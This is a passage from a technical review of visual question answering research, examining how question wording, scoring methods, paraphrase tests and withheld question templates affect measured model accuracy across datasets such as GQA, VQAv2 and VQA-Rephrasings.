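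They also compared real datasets and concluded that differences in meaning hurt models more than differences in syntax. One of their reasons was that LXMERT scored 51.5% on VQAv2 after training on GQA and 31.4% after training on VG, even though VG's syntax is closer to VQAv2's. But VG has no yes/no questions, and LXMERT's pretraining included data from GQA and VQAv2. Either fact could explain the gap, regardless of how much syntax matters.

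Chao and colleagues (2018) instead tried to undo the differences by training a small network to transform the questions of one dataset so that they statistically resembled those of the other. A model trained on VQA without its yes/no questions scored 53.4% on the multiple-choice dataset Visual7W, against 65.7% for a model trained on Visual7W itself. Transforming only the questions raised the score to 53.6%, and transforming only the correct answers raised it to 54.5%. Transforming the questions, correct answers and wrong options together raised it to 58.5%.

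A gain of 0.2 points suggests that question wording hardly mattered, but the transformation may have been too weak because it worked on the average of a question's word vectors, which ignores word order. The wrong options had a larger effect. When both datasets used wrong options generated by the same automatic procedure, the drop shrank from 12.3 points (65.7% to 53.4%) to 5.9 points (52.0% to 46.1%).

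*CrossVQA* (Akula, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2021) combined images from one dataset with questions in the style of another. The researchers trained a model to generate questions and answers in the style of either VQAv2 or VizWiz, then applied it to photographs from both datasets and from a third collection, Open Images. Crowd workers removed irrelevant questions and corrected wrong answers. The researchers then tested three models trained on VQAv2.

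| Model | VQAv2 photographs, VQAv2 style | VQAv2 photographs, VizWiz style | Open Images photographs, VQAv2 style | VizWiz photographs, VQAv2 style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 62.5% | 57.8% | 44.8% | 26.6% |
| LXMERT | 60.1% | 50.5% | 38.6% | 25.0% |
| VisualBERT | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.6% | 21.4% |

Changing the question style lowered scores by 3 to 10 points, while changing to VizWiz photographs lowered them by 35 to 37. Akula and colleagues concluded that visual differences matter more than differences in language. Their conclusion is convincing for VizWiz, and the Open Images results suggest it holds for some other photographs too. But it has little bearing on GQA and VG, where the images are almost the same.

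The generated questions also do not test whether a model relies on question format among questions with the same answer. A question in the VizWiz style might begin "Can you please tell me", but nothing ensures that an answer such as "dog" appears with question formats that rarely had this answer in training. The generator changed the answers along with the questions, so the two columns for VQAv2 photographs differ in answers as well as style.

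### Correct answers marked wrong

String matching against the reference answers favours models fine-tuned on the same dataset, because they learn how its annotators usually phrase answers. For example, the reference answer to a "Where is ...?" question in VG may be "on table", so a model fine-tuned on VQAv2 gets no credit for answering "table".

Agrawal and colleagues estimated the effect by asking crowd workers to rate answers from the discriminative and generative versions of ViLBERT, fine-tuned on VQAv2, GQA or VG. They used 10,000 random questions from each of those three datasets and 1,440 answerable questions from VizWiz. Five people judged each answer, which counted as correct if at least four accepted it.

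Accuracy was up to 33.5 points higher with human ratings than with string matching. Out-of-distribution scores rose more than in-distribution scores on most datasets, so string matching had exaggerated the drop, but human ratings did not eliminate it. The generative model gained more than the discriminative one because its answers were longer and more varied.

The ratings also have problems. For 32% of the questions, the five raters split three to two, and all of these answers counted as wrong. In some cases the human score was lower than the automatic one, partly because of errors in the reference answers. The researchers also did not report ratings for individual answer classes, so it is unclear how much of the drop on "dog" comes from scoring.

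Scoring could be especially important for that class. If the question is "What kind of animal is on the leash?", the answer has to be a specific animal, but "What is on the leash?" can also be answered with "animal" or "pet", which a person might accept. String matching rejects both if the reference is "dog", so removing the category word can lower the score even when the model understands the question and the picture.

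### Scoring by language model

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) developed one such method, LAVE, in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. The judge receives the question, the reference answers, the model's answer and eight worked examples, but not the image. It writes a short justification and gives a rating of 1, 2 or 3, which LAVE converts to a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

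Of about 22,000 answers rated by people, 16% were accepted by the raters but rejected by string matching. In a sample of 400 such cases, the most common reasons were that the question had several valid answers (34%), that the answer was more or less detailed than the reference (28%), and that it was a synonym (21%). LAVE's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, compared with 0.60 for string matching.

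The improvement depends on the dataset. For the BLIP model fine-tuned on VQAv2 and tested on VG, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.58. For the version fine-tuned on VG and tested on VQAv2, it fell from 0.85 to 0.84. VG has one reference answer per question, so string matching misses more correct answers there than in VQAv2, which has ten.

The judge also accepts some wrong answers. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" Such mistakes are a particular problem for research on question format because the wrong answer repeats the category word in the question. A judge that accepts "animal" as an answer to "What kind of animal is this?" would raise the score only for the format that includes the category word, making the effect of removing that word look larger.

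Newer judges agree with people more often, but short answers are still difficult to grade. In *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in VLMs, the judge agreed with the consensus of three annotators on 93.6% of 484 answers. The judge was too lenient on answers of one to three words, the usual length in VQA, and the researchers had to correct for this. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between a judge's scores and human ratings. In most of the disagreements it examined, the judge had matched keywords superficially or been too lenient.

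String matching still dominates the official scoring of short-answer VQA, according to *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026). *MagiC* (2025), a test of visual reasoning, replaced GQA's exact matching with a language model because exact matching fails to recognise synonyms. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which includes image questions that require local knowledge, language-model judges correlated with human ratings at around 0.6 to 0.8, and string-overlap metrics were in about the same range. For a study of question format, it is safest to score every wording with both string matching and a language model, and have people check a sample of the disagreements.

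### What the object examples compare

Even with perfect scoring, a harder test set could account for part of each drop in accuracy for "dog", "cat" and "chair". The published accuracies come from same-model comparisons, unlike the ranking of answer classes, so they do not isolate the effect of question format.

On average, VG does not appear to be the harder test when only the answers it shares with GQA are counted. On those answers, discriminative ViLBERT scored 59.6% when fine-tuned and tested on VG, and 52.3% when fine-tuned and tested on GQA. When fine-tuned on GQA and tested on VG, it scored 39.2%, which is 13.1 points below the GQA-only score and 20.4 points below the VG-only score. If "dog" followed this pattern, its 47-point drop between the GQA and VG tests would understate the loss caused by fine-tuning on GQA instead of VG. But dogs could be an exception, because "Who is ...?"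 gives any model less information than "What animal ...?"

Comparing models on the same test would account for this difference in information, but not for other differences between the fine-tuning sets. GQA and VG have different numbers of questions about dogs and different answer priors. To isolate the effect of question format, researchers would have to control both the test questions and the fine-tuning data.

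### A two-by-two test

Researchers could rule out other causes of the drop by using two fine-tuning sets and two wordings of each test question. Both fine-tuning sets would contain the same photographs and the same number of each answer, but one would ask about animals with the category word (format K, "What kind of animal is on the leash?") and the other without it (format W, "What is on the leash?"). A model fine-tuned on each set would then answer both wordings of every test question, with the image and the correct answer unchanged.

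Let A(f, w) be the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on format f when the test question has wording w. The quantity of interest is a difference of differences:

D = [A(K, K) − A(K, W)] − [A(W, K) − A(W, W)].

The first bracket is how much performance the model fine-tuned on K loses when the category word is removed. The second is the same loss for the model fine-tuned on W, whose fine-tuning questions had no category word. D is 0 if wording W is simply harder, because both models then lose the same amount, and positive if each model does better on the wording it was fine-tuned on.

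Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested with "What kind of animal ...?" | Tested with "What ...?" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format K | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Format W | 72% | 65% | 7 points |

D is 35 − 7 = 28 points. Suppose that wording W is harder by e points for both models, and that an unfamiliar format lowers either model's score by m points. The model fine-tuned on K then loses e + m = 35 points, and the model fine-tuned on W loses e − m = 7, because the familiar format partly makes up for the missing information. This gives e = 21 and m = 14, so only 14 of the first model's 35 lost points would be due to format and the other 21 to the harder question. If the second model had also lost 35 points, m would be 0, even though the first model's results would be the same.

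This calculation assumes that the two effects add up, which fails when accuracies are close to 0% or 100%. A model that already scores 98% on one wording can gain at most two percentage points from familiarity with it. The researchers would also need to repeat the fine-tuning several times, since two models trained on identical data can differ by chance.

The 2022 study has the numbers for a rougher version of this test. On shared answers, discriminative ViLBERT fine-tuned on GQA scored 52.3% on GQA and 39.2% on VG, while the model fine-tuned on VG scored 35.1% on GQA and 59.6% on VG. This gives

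D = (52.3 − 39.2) − (35.1 − 59.6) = 37.6,

or an average cost of 18.8 points for being tested on the other dataset. The calculation removes any general difference in difficulty between the datasets. But the 18.8 points still include the effects of answer frequency, answer priors, reasoning and scoring as well as wording, because the photographs and answers were not matched and each dataset kept its own questions.

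## Rewording questions while the image and answer stay fixed

In a *paraphrase test*, a model answers several wordings of the same question about the same photograph, and the correct answer stays the same. A lower score on the new wordings therefore cannot come from missing answers, rare answers or different photographs. This avoids much of what complicates comparing GQA with VG. But it is only half of the two-by-two test, because there is no second model fine-tuned on the other wording.

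### How people reworded VQAv2's questions

Shah and colleagues built a paraphrase test called VQA-Rephrasings from VQAv2's validation set. They picked one question at random for each of 40,504 photographs. Annotators saw each question and its answer, but not the photograph, and wrote three new wordings with the same meaning. Annotators then compared each new wording with the original and rejected it if it was ungrammatical or could have a different answer.

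The first stage produced 121,512 rewordings. Annotators rejected 1,320 of them, about 1%, and these went back to the first stage for another attempt. Including the originals, the dataset has 162,016 questions, or four wordings for each photograph.

The instructions suggested using synonyms, changing the word order or making the question shorter. They also gave three examples of bad rewordings for "What color are the plastic utensils?", which has the answer "white":

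- "Do you think the plastic utensils are white in color?" asks for a yes or no.
- "Plastic utensils, what color?" is ungrammatical.
- "What color are the utensils?" leaves out "plastic".

Shah and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on 50 questions and got the best rewordings when they showed only invalid examples.

Some of the published rewordings are imperfect. "Is this a low calorie meal?" became "Is this meal healthy?", which is a different question. "How high is the plane in the sky?" became "What altitude is the plane flying at?", which "very high" doesn't properly answer, though it fits the original. Another rewording of the same question, "Do you know the plane's current altitude?", is literally a yes/no question. A model that answers such rewordings correctly can therefore be marked wrong, and Shah and colleagues did not report how well people answer them.

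### The consensus score

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model answers the same questions correctly in every wording. Shah and colleagues therefore introduced the *consensus score*. If a question has n wordings and the model answers c of them correctly, its consensus score for subsets of size k is

CS(k) = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. It is the share of subsets of size k in which every answer is correct. Suppose a model answers three of four wordings of a question about a dog correctly:

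| Subset size | Subsets in total | Subsets with every answer correct | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all questions, CS(1) is the share of individual wordings the model answers correctly, and CS(4) is the share of questions it answers correctly in all four wordings.

The consensus score counts an answer as correct if its VQA accuracy is above zero, so one matching annotator out of ten is enough. A model that switches from "dog" to "puppy" when a question is reworded can therefore keep a perfect consensus score while its ordinary accuracy falls.

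Shah and colleagues tested four models trained on VQAv2. BUTD had won the 2017 VQA Challenge, and a group of Pythia models had won in 2018.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, rewordings | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.1% | 46.9% | 56.7% | 43.6% | 38.9% | 32.8% |
| BUTD | 61.5% | 51.2% | 60.6% | 47.0% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Pythia | 64.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 52.0% | 45.9% | 39.5% |
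| BAN | 65.0% | 55.9% | 64.9% | 53.1% | 47.5% | 39.9% |

Accuracy was 9 to 12 points lower on the reworded questions. MUTAN's accuracy fell the most, although it was the only one of the four models with an encoder pretrained on whole sentences, which one might expect to help with rewording.

Pythia answered 63.4% of individual wordings correctly, but got all four wordings right for only 39.5% of questions. That second figure is about halfway between the 16% (0.634⁴) expected if errors were spread over the wordings at random and the 63.4% expected if wording made no difference. In one of the worst cases, Pythia answered four versions of "What is in the basket?" with "banana", "remote", "paper" and "pizza".

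The published consensus scores are inconsistent. The score for a question with three correct answers falls by 0.25 from CS(2) to CS(3) and by another 0.25 from CS(3) to CS(4), as in the example above. The score for a question with two correct answers falls only from CS(2) to CS(3), and no other question contributes to either drop. The average therefore cannot fall more from CS(3) to CS(4) than from CS(2) to CS(3). However, BAN's average falls by 5.6 points and then by 7.6, and the scores for MUTAN and Pythia have the same problem. Either some of the numbers are wrong or the researchers calculated them differently from their definition. The accuracies in the first two columns are safer to rely on.

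The paper also proposes cycle-consistent training, which uses automatically generated rewordings and raised all of these scores.

### Flip rate and answer entropy

Other measures compare a model's answers with each other, regardless of whether they are correct. The simplest is the *flip rate*. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a paraphrase test of yes/no questions about chest X-rays, defines it as the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase gets a different answer from the original.

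Researchers also use "flip rate" for the share of individual paraphrases that change the answer. If one of four paraphrases changes the answer, the flip rate for that question is 100% by the first definition and 25% by the second. PSF-Med formally defines the rate by question but reports it by paraphrase in its main results table.

The share of questions with at least one changed answer also rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the expected share is 1 − 0.95³ = 14% with three paraphrases and 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% with five. The same happens when researchers alter the image instead of the question. In Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, slight changes to an image changed one model's answer in 7% of cases, but 36% of images had at least one changed answer across 27 such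 changes.

The flip rate also depends on which wording counts as the original. Suppose a model answers "cat" to one wording and "dog" to three others. If the "cat" wording is the original, all three paraphrases count as flips, but if a "dog" wording is the original, only one does. Comparing every pair of wordings avoids this problem, because three of the six pairs disagree whichever wording is the original. Sadanandan and Behzadan calculated this pairwise rate for 500 questions and found that it correlated strongly with their flip rate (0.94) and ranked the models in the same order.

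*Answer entropy* needs no original wording either. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate it as

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of wordings to which the model gives answer a, and the sum runs over all its different answers. With natural logarithms, four identical answers give H = 0, and three "dog" answers and one "cat" give 0.56. Pythia's four answers about the basket give log 4 = 1.39, the highest possible value for four wordings. Rosenfeld and colleagues call a question stable if its entropy is exactly zero. Like the flip rate, entropy treats "sofa" and "couch" as different answers, so it works best when the possible answers are few and fixed.

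Entropy can also refer to a model's uncertainty about its answer to a single wording, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) uses this measure to predict which of a medical VLM's answers will flip when the question is reworded. A randomly chosen answer that flipped had higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one about 82% of the time.

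### Consistent but wrong

A model that answers "yes" to every question is perfectly consistent. Its answer never changes when a question is reworded, so its answer entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. If "yes" is correct for half the questions, its accuracy is 50%. Its consensus score is also 50% for every subset size k, because it gets every wording right for half the questions and every wording wrong for the rest. A consensus score that doesn't fall as k increases therefore indicates consistency, and its value shows how often the consistent answer is correct.

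In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained a medical vision-language model only to give matching outputs for paraphrases. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

A model can also be consistent because it makes little use of the image. PSF-Med tests for this by replacing the X-ray with a plain grey picture. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, had a flip rate of 9.4%, compared with 18.2% for the 4-billion-parameter version. But it also gave the same answer without the X-ray 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller model, so some of its consistency may come from guessing based on the question. A lower flip rate does not always go with less use of the image, since a third model, CheXagent, flipped more often than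 either and still kept 71% of its answers without the X-ray.

A model can also be accurate despite a high flip rate, so the two measures are informative only together. The medical model in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* was 78.7% accurate on one dataset, even though 74% of its predictions flipped.

### CARETS: controlled changes to the question

When people reword questions freely, they may change several things at once. For CARETS, Jimenez and colleagues used a program to write both versions of each question, so that the versions differed in one known way. The program filled about 200 sentence patterns with objects and attributes from the scene graphs of GQA's validation images. For questions with the answer "no", it added plausible objects that were not in the scene graph. The questions are either yes/no or list two or three options.

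In four of the six CARETS tests, the correct answer stays the same after the change, and in the other two it changes. *Self-consistency* is the share of pairs in which the model's answers stay the same or change as they should, whether or not they are correct. The table gives the results for LXMERT, the most accurate of the six models tested, and for people.

| Test | Example of a change | Correct answer | LXMERT's self-consistency | People's self-consistency |
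|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "What color is the bottle on the shelf, white or blue?" → "Does the color of the bottle on the shelf seem more white or blue?" | Same | 83.8% | 96.6% |
| Order | "a van or a truck" → "a truck or a van" | Same | 71.0% | 98.8% |
| Category words | "a green jacket" → "any green clothes" | Same | 83.5% | 94.0% |
| Background | Blurring, masking or cropping irrelevant parts of the image | Same | 78.6% | 89.0% |
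| Opposites | "short" → "long" | Different | 71.1% | 89.0% |
| Negation | "any apples" → "no apples" | Different | 28.1% | 88.5% |

LXMERT handled rephrasing better than most of the other changes. It did worst on negation, where it usually gave the same answer to a question and its opposite.

Self-consistency does not measure correctness, so Jimenez and colleagues also report *comprehensive accuracy*, the share of pairs in which both answers are correct. The next table compares all six models, which the researchers trained on GQA. The last two columns give self-consistency on the category-word test.

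| Model | Rephrasing: accuracy | Rephrasing: self-consistency | Rephrasing: comprehensive accuracy | Specific to general word | General to specific word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 37.6% | 68.9% | 28.9% | 75% | 72% |
| BAN | 55.9% | 82.3% | 50.2% | 75% | 79% |
| ViLBERT | 56.4% | 86.4% | 51.6% | 69% | 84% |
| MMBT | 56.9% | 81.7% | 50.8% | 61% | 80% |
| VisualBERT | 59.8% | 83.6% | 53.9% | 68% | 80% |
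| LXMERT | 67.8% | 83.8% | 61.9% | 80% | 87% |
| People | 86.2% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 91% | 96% |

ViLBERT was the most self-consistent model on rephrased questions, but its accuracy was 11 points lower than LXMERT's. It gave the same wrong answer twice in 34.8% of pairs (86.4 − 51.6), compared with 21.9% for LXMERT.

In CARETS, no model's accuracy differed by more than 0.7 points between the original and rephrased questions. LXMERT changed its answer in 16% of pairs, but about as many changes went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In VQA-Rephrasings, accuracy fell by 9 to 12 points. The results probably differ because CARETS takes both wordings from the same set of patterns, so neither should be more familiar to the model. In VQA-Rephrasings, the original questions come from the same collection as the training questions, while the rewordings do not. This fits the idea that models do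 better on familiar wordings, although faulty rewordings could also account for some of the drop.

Jimenez and colleagues wrote 95,000 more questions using CARETS patterns and GQA's training images, and added them to LXMERT's training data. The model's accuracy on the rephrasing test rose from 67.8% to 84.0%, close to human accuracy, and its self-consistency rose to 94.1%, while its accuracy on GQA itself did not change. The model seems to have had most of the visual ability it needed, and mainly lacked training on this kind of question. However, the new questions used the same patterns as the test, so the result does not show that the model would do better on other wordings.

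Response format also matters. Across the rephrasing and order tests, LXMERT was self-consistent on 89.3% of yes/no pairs but only 69.7% of pairs that listed options, while people were about equally accurate on both. Part of LXMERT's gap is expected, because two random yes/no answers agree half the time, while two random choices from three options agree a third of the time.

### Category words in CARETS

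The category-word test is the closest to the dog example, but its rewordings are not paraphrases, because they preserve the answer but change the question's meaning. If the answer is "yes", the program replaces a specific word with a more general one, changing "Do you see a jogging woman?" to "Do you see a jogging person?" If the answer is "no", it replaces a general word with a more specific one, because a picture without a jogging person cannot contain a jogging woman.

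All the models except the simplest, CNN+LSTM, were less consistent when the general word replaced the specific one. ViLBERT gave the same answer in 69% of these pairs, compared with 84% in the other direction. Jimenez and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise a steak but answer "no" when asked whether there is any meat. However, a tendency to answer "no" to unfamiliar questions would produce the same pattern, because the correct answer is always "yes" when the general word replaces the specific one and always "no" in the other direction.

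Both versions of these questions have only "yes" or "no" answers. A model that passes the test correctly treats a jacket as clothing, but it might still answer "dog" only when the question includes the word "animal". To test this, researchers would have to remove the category word from an open-ended question.

### FRAMES-VQA: rewordings before and after fine-tuning

In FRAMES-VQA, Huang and colleagues tested PaliGemma-3B before and after fine-tuning it on VQAv2. The test sets were VQAv2 and nine other datasets, including VQA-Rephrasings. Neither VQA-Rephrasings nor CARETS compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, and the models they tested are several years old.

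Standard fine-tuning raised PaliGemma's score from 54.4% to 86.3% on VQAv2 and from 50.1% to 78.9% on VQA-Rephrasings, so about nine tenths of the improvement carried over to the rephrased questions. The VQA-Rephrasings score was 92% of the VQAv2 score before fine-tuning and 91% afterwards. The gap between the scores grew from 4.3 to 7.4 points, but the model also had more correct answers to lose, so the wider gap may not mean that it became more dependent on wording.

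The drop on rewordings is also small compared with the drops on datasets that differ in more ways. The fine-tuned model scored 48.3% on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, 42.1% on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, and 22.9% on VizWiz.

Huang and colleagues compared standard fine-tuning with five other methods, several of which try to preserve what the model learned in pretraining:

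- *Linear probing* trains only the last layer.
- *LP-FT* starts with linear probing and then fine-tunes the rest of the model.
- *WiSE-FT* averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.
- *FTP* limits how far each layer's weights can move from their pretrained values.
- *SPD* restricts this movement only in layers where the latest update conflicts with earlier progress.

| Method | VQAv2 | VQA-Rephrasings | Gap | Share retained |
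|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4% | 50.1% | 4.3 points | 92% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 86.3% | 78.9% | 7.4 points | 91% |
| Linear probing | 78.2% | 69.6% | 8.6 points | 89% |
| LP-FT | 86.0% | 76.5% | 9.5 points | 89% |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4% | 66.4% | 4.9 points | 93% |
| FTP | 81.8% | 76.7% | 5.1 points | 94% |
| SPD | 87.4% | 79.5% | 7.9 points | 91% |

WiSE-FT has the smallest gap of the fine-tuned models, but it is not the best one to use because it scores 12.5 points lower on VQA-Rephrasings than standard fine-tuning. SPD has a larger gap than standard fine-tuning but scores slightly higher on both datasets. The most informative comparison is between LP-FT and standard fine-tuning, because their VQAv2 scores are almost equal. LP-FT's gap is 2.1 points larger, so the way a model is fine-tuned may affect how well it handles new wordings. But each method has only one result,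 so such a small difference could be chance.

### Original questions in the test set

The gaps in the table may be too small, because about a quarter of the test questions seem to be original VQAv2 questions. Huang and colleagues list 162,020 test questions for VQA-Rephrasings, which is almost exactly the number of originals plus the 121,512 rewordings.

If the fine-tuned model scored 86.3% on these originals, as it did on VQAv2 as a whole, its accuracy r on the rewordings alone follows from

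78.9 = (86.3 + 3r) / 4,

which gives r = 76.4%. The gap would then be 9.9 points instead of 7.4. Before fine-tuning, the gap would be 5.8 points instead of 4.3. The share retained would be 89% in both cases, so the comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning would come out the same.

The gaps may also be too large, because the originals in VQA-Rephrasings seem to be slightly harder than VQAv2's validation questions in general. The four models that Shah and colleagues tested scored 1.1 to 3.5 points lower on these originals than on the full validation set. If the same is true of PaliGemma, its gap after fine-tuning is about 5 to 8 points. The effect of rewording on this model is therefore probably between 5 and 10 points. Separate scores for the originals and the rewordings would determine its size.

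### How far the rewordings are from VQAv2

Huang and colleagues show their Mahalanobis distances from VQAv2 only in a colour chart, but they give numbers for maximum mean discrepancy, which Zhang and colleagues had used to compare datasets. VQAv2's own validation questions score 20.02 on the scale used here with the fine-tuned model, so only differences from that value matter.

| Dataset | Question distance | Difference from VQAv2 |
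|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 20.02 | 0 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | 20.10 | 0.08 |
| IV-VQA | 20.12 | 0.10 |
| TextVQA | 21.92 | 1.90 |
| VizWiz | 23.18 | 3.16 |

By this measure, the questions in VQA-Rephrasings are barely further from VQAv2 than VQAv2 is from itself. The questions in IV-VQA are slightly further away, even though IV-VQA changes only the photographs. The measure therefore shows no clear shift in VQA-Rephrasings, even though accuracy falls there. Either the rewordings are very similar to ordinary VQAv2 questions, or the measure does not capture the differences that affect the model. It compares averages over all the words in a question, so it could easily fail to detect the loss of a single important word.

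In another analysis, researchers examined how much unusual questions affect the model's combined representation of image and question. For each image–question pair, they measured the distance from the training data for the question alone, the image alone and both together. After standard fine-tuning, the correlation between question distance and joint distance rose from 0.34 to 0.48, while the correlation between image distance and joint distance fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.29. They concluded that fine-tuning increases the influence of question shifts.

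This is weak evidence that fine-tuning makes models depend on question format. The correlations, like the distances, do not separate wording from content. They also don't predict which methods best retain their accuracy when questions are reworded. FTP retained the largest share of its accuracy on VQA-Rephrasings, but its question correlation was 0.58, higher than for standard fine-tuning.

The correlation of 0.61 that Huang and colleagues report for linear probing is also puzzling. By their description, this method changes only the last layer, and they took their measurements before that layer, so the correlation should have stayed at 0.34.

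Huang and colleagues also examined attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input draws on the others. For pairs close to the training data, attention from question words to the question was 1.90 times as high as their attention to the image. For more distant pairs, the ratio was 1.42. They suggest that models may rely on shortcuts in the text when questions are familiar. However, attention weights alone do not show what caused an answer.

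### Why few rewordings drop the category word

The annotators who wrote the questions in VQA-Rephrasings had good reason to stay close to the originals. They were instructed to preserve the meaning, and one of the three bad examples they were shown was bad because it left out the descriptive word "plastic". An annotator who had just read that example would probably also keep "animal" in "What kind of animal is this?"

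The examples that Shah and colleagues published fit this expectation. Three of the original questions clearly name the category of the answer, using the words "food", "game" and "occasion", and eight of their nine rewordings keep that word. The exception changes "What game are they playing?" to "What is everyone playing?", where "playing" still suggests a game. Some rewordings add a category word, as all three rewordings of "What is this person doing?" do with "activity". These are a few selected examples, and nobody has published a count for the whole dataset.

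The annotators also could not see the photographs. An annotator who read "What kind of animal is this?" could change it to "Which animal is shown here?", but could not come up with "What is on the leash?" without knowing that there was a leash. The method therefore could not produce the kind of difference that Agrawal and colleagues found between GQA and VG.

These tests also do not account for which wordings appeared with each answer in the training data. "What is the location of the nike sign?" is a rewording of "Where is the nike sign?", but the training set may contain many questions of both kinds.

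VQA-Rephrasings could support a closer analysis because Shah and colleagues linked each rewording to its original question. Researchers could, for example, select the questions with the answer "dog", count how often each question format occurs with that answer in VQAv2's training set, and compare a model's accuracy on common and rare formats. None of the three studies did this. Lower accuracy on rare formats would support the conjecture about question format, but those formats might also be harder in themselves. Ruling that out would require changing the formats in the training set.

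## Withholding a question format from training

Researchers can control the wording of both training and test questions by removing a question format from the training data and then testing the model on that format. A paraphrase test controls only the wording of the test questions. All the questions can come from one dataset, whereas Agrawal and colleagues changed the photographs, answers and wording together when they tested models on a second dataset.

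### The GQA structure split

Hudson and Manning ran a test of this kind on GQA in *Learning by Abstraction*. GQA's annotations link words in each question to objects in the photograph. In "What color is the book on the table?", for example, "book" and "table" each have a link. Hudson and Manning blanked out the linked words, sorted the questions into groups with the same remaining pattern, and put some groups in the training set and the others in the test set. This *structure split* has about 800,000 questions, 80% of them for training. They gave four examples:

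| Pattern in training | Pattern in the test |
|---|---|
| "What is the (object) covered by?" | "What is covering the (object)?" |
| "Is there a (object) in the image?" | "Do you see any (object)s in the photo?" |
| "What is the (object) made of?" | "What material makes up the (object)?" |
| "What's the name of the (object) that is (attribute)?" | "What is the (attribute) (object) called?" |

Both questions in each pair ask for the same information. None of the test patterns removes a category word, and the third adds one ("material"), so these changes are easier than the change from "What animal ...?" to "Who is ...?"

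They also made a *content split*, which withholds kinds of object instead of wordings. Every test question mentions food or animals, but no training question does. The table compares both splits with GQA's ordinary test. MAC, an earlier model by the same researchers, answers in several reasoning steps. Their newer model, the Neural State Machine, turns the photograph into a graph of objects and relations and moves through it step by step.

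| Model | Ordinary test | Structure split | Content split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 28.9% | 14.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer for the type and object | 31.2% | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| Image only | 17.8% | 18.7% | 17.5% |
| Question only | 41.1% | 32.9% | 21.1% |
| Simple model with image and question | 46.6% | 36.5% | 25.0% |
| BUTD | 49.7% | 41.8% | 29.7% |
| MAC | 54.1% | 47.3% | 31.1% |
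| Neural State Machine | 63.2% | 55.7% | 40.2% |

The four models that use both image and question scored 7 to 10 points lower on the structure split than on the ordinary test. Withheld wording cannot be the only reason, because the score of the first baseline in the table also fell by half, and that baseline ignores wording and always gives the most common answer for the question type. The withheld patterns must therefore differ from ordinary GQA questions in their answers or question types. The training set was also smaller, with about 640,000 questions instead of 943,000.

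A control model could separate these effects. Researchers would train it on the same number of questions with no pattern withheld, then test it on the same questions as the other models. Hudson and Manning did not report such a control.

"Learning by Abstraction: The Neural State Machine" presents the results as evidence that the model generalises well to new linguistic structures. The model had the highest score on the structure split, but its lead over MAC was 8.5 points there and 9.1 points on the ordinary test. By this comparison, it is more accurate overall but no less sensitive to wording.

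On the content split, the same four models scored 20 to 23 points lower than on the ordinary test. This larger drop is weak evidence about sensitivity to question format, because a model trained without questions about animals has no chance to learn when to answer "dog", however the question is worded.

### Surface form and program

Every GQA question has a *program*, a list of the steps that lead to its answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the steps are to find the table, check that it is white, find the apple on it and report the apple's colour. "What is the bed covered by?" and "What is covering the bed?" require the same steps, so they can share a program even though their *surface form*, or wording, differs.

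Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2021) objected in *COVR* that the structure split divides questions by surface form, so identical programs appear in training and test. This made the split unsuitable for their aim of testing *compositional generalisation*, the ability to combine familiar reasoning steps in new ways. A model may already have been trained on the combination of steps that a test question requires.

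The shared programs are an advantage for studying question format because they rule out unfamiliar reasoning as a cause of wrong answers. If the program were new as well as the wording, either could cause an error.

Bogin and colleagues' own dataset, also called COVR, contains questions about sets of up to five photographs, written by a program from 15 templates. The researchers withheld some templates from training. They also trained control models on random samples of about the same size from the full training set, a comparison the GQA experiment lacked. The results below are for VisualBERT.

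| Example of the withheld template | Template withheld | Control | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the towel that is on a floor pink?" | 0.0% | 75.4% | 49.6% |
| "The man is carrying a (object) or (object)?" | 1.6% | 62.6% | 52.0% |
| "Do all dogs have the same color?" | 71.2% | 76.9% | 50.4% |

The towel question has only two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. A score of 0% almost certainly means the model gave the wrong kind of answer. The training data still had questions like "Is the table that is under donuts dark or tan?", which begin the same way but have an attribute as the answer. The model had probably learned to answer questions with this opening by naming an attribute. ViLBERT also scored 0% on this template, compared with 70.0% for its control.

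Withholding the format "Do all dogs have the same color?" lowered performance by less than 6 points, perhaps because the training data still had similar questions, such as whether a dog and a cat have the same colour. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend on which other formats resemble the missing one and whether they call for the same kind of answer.

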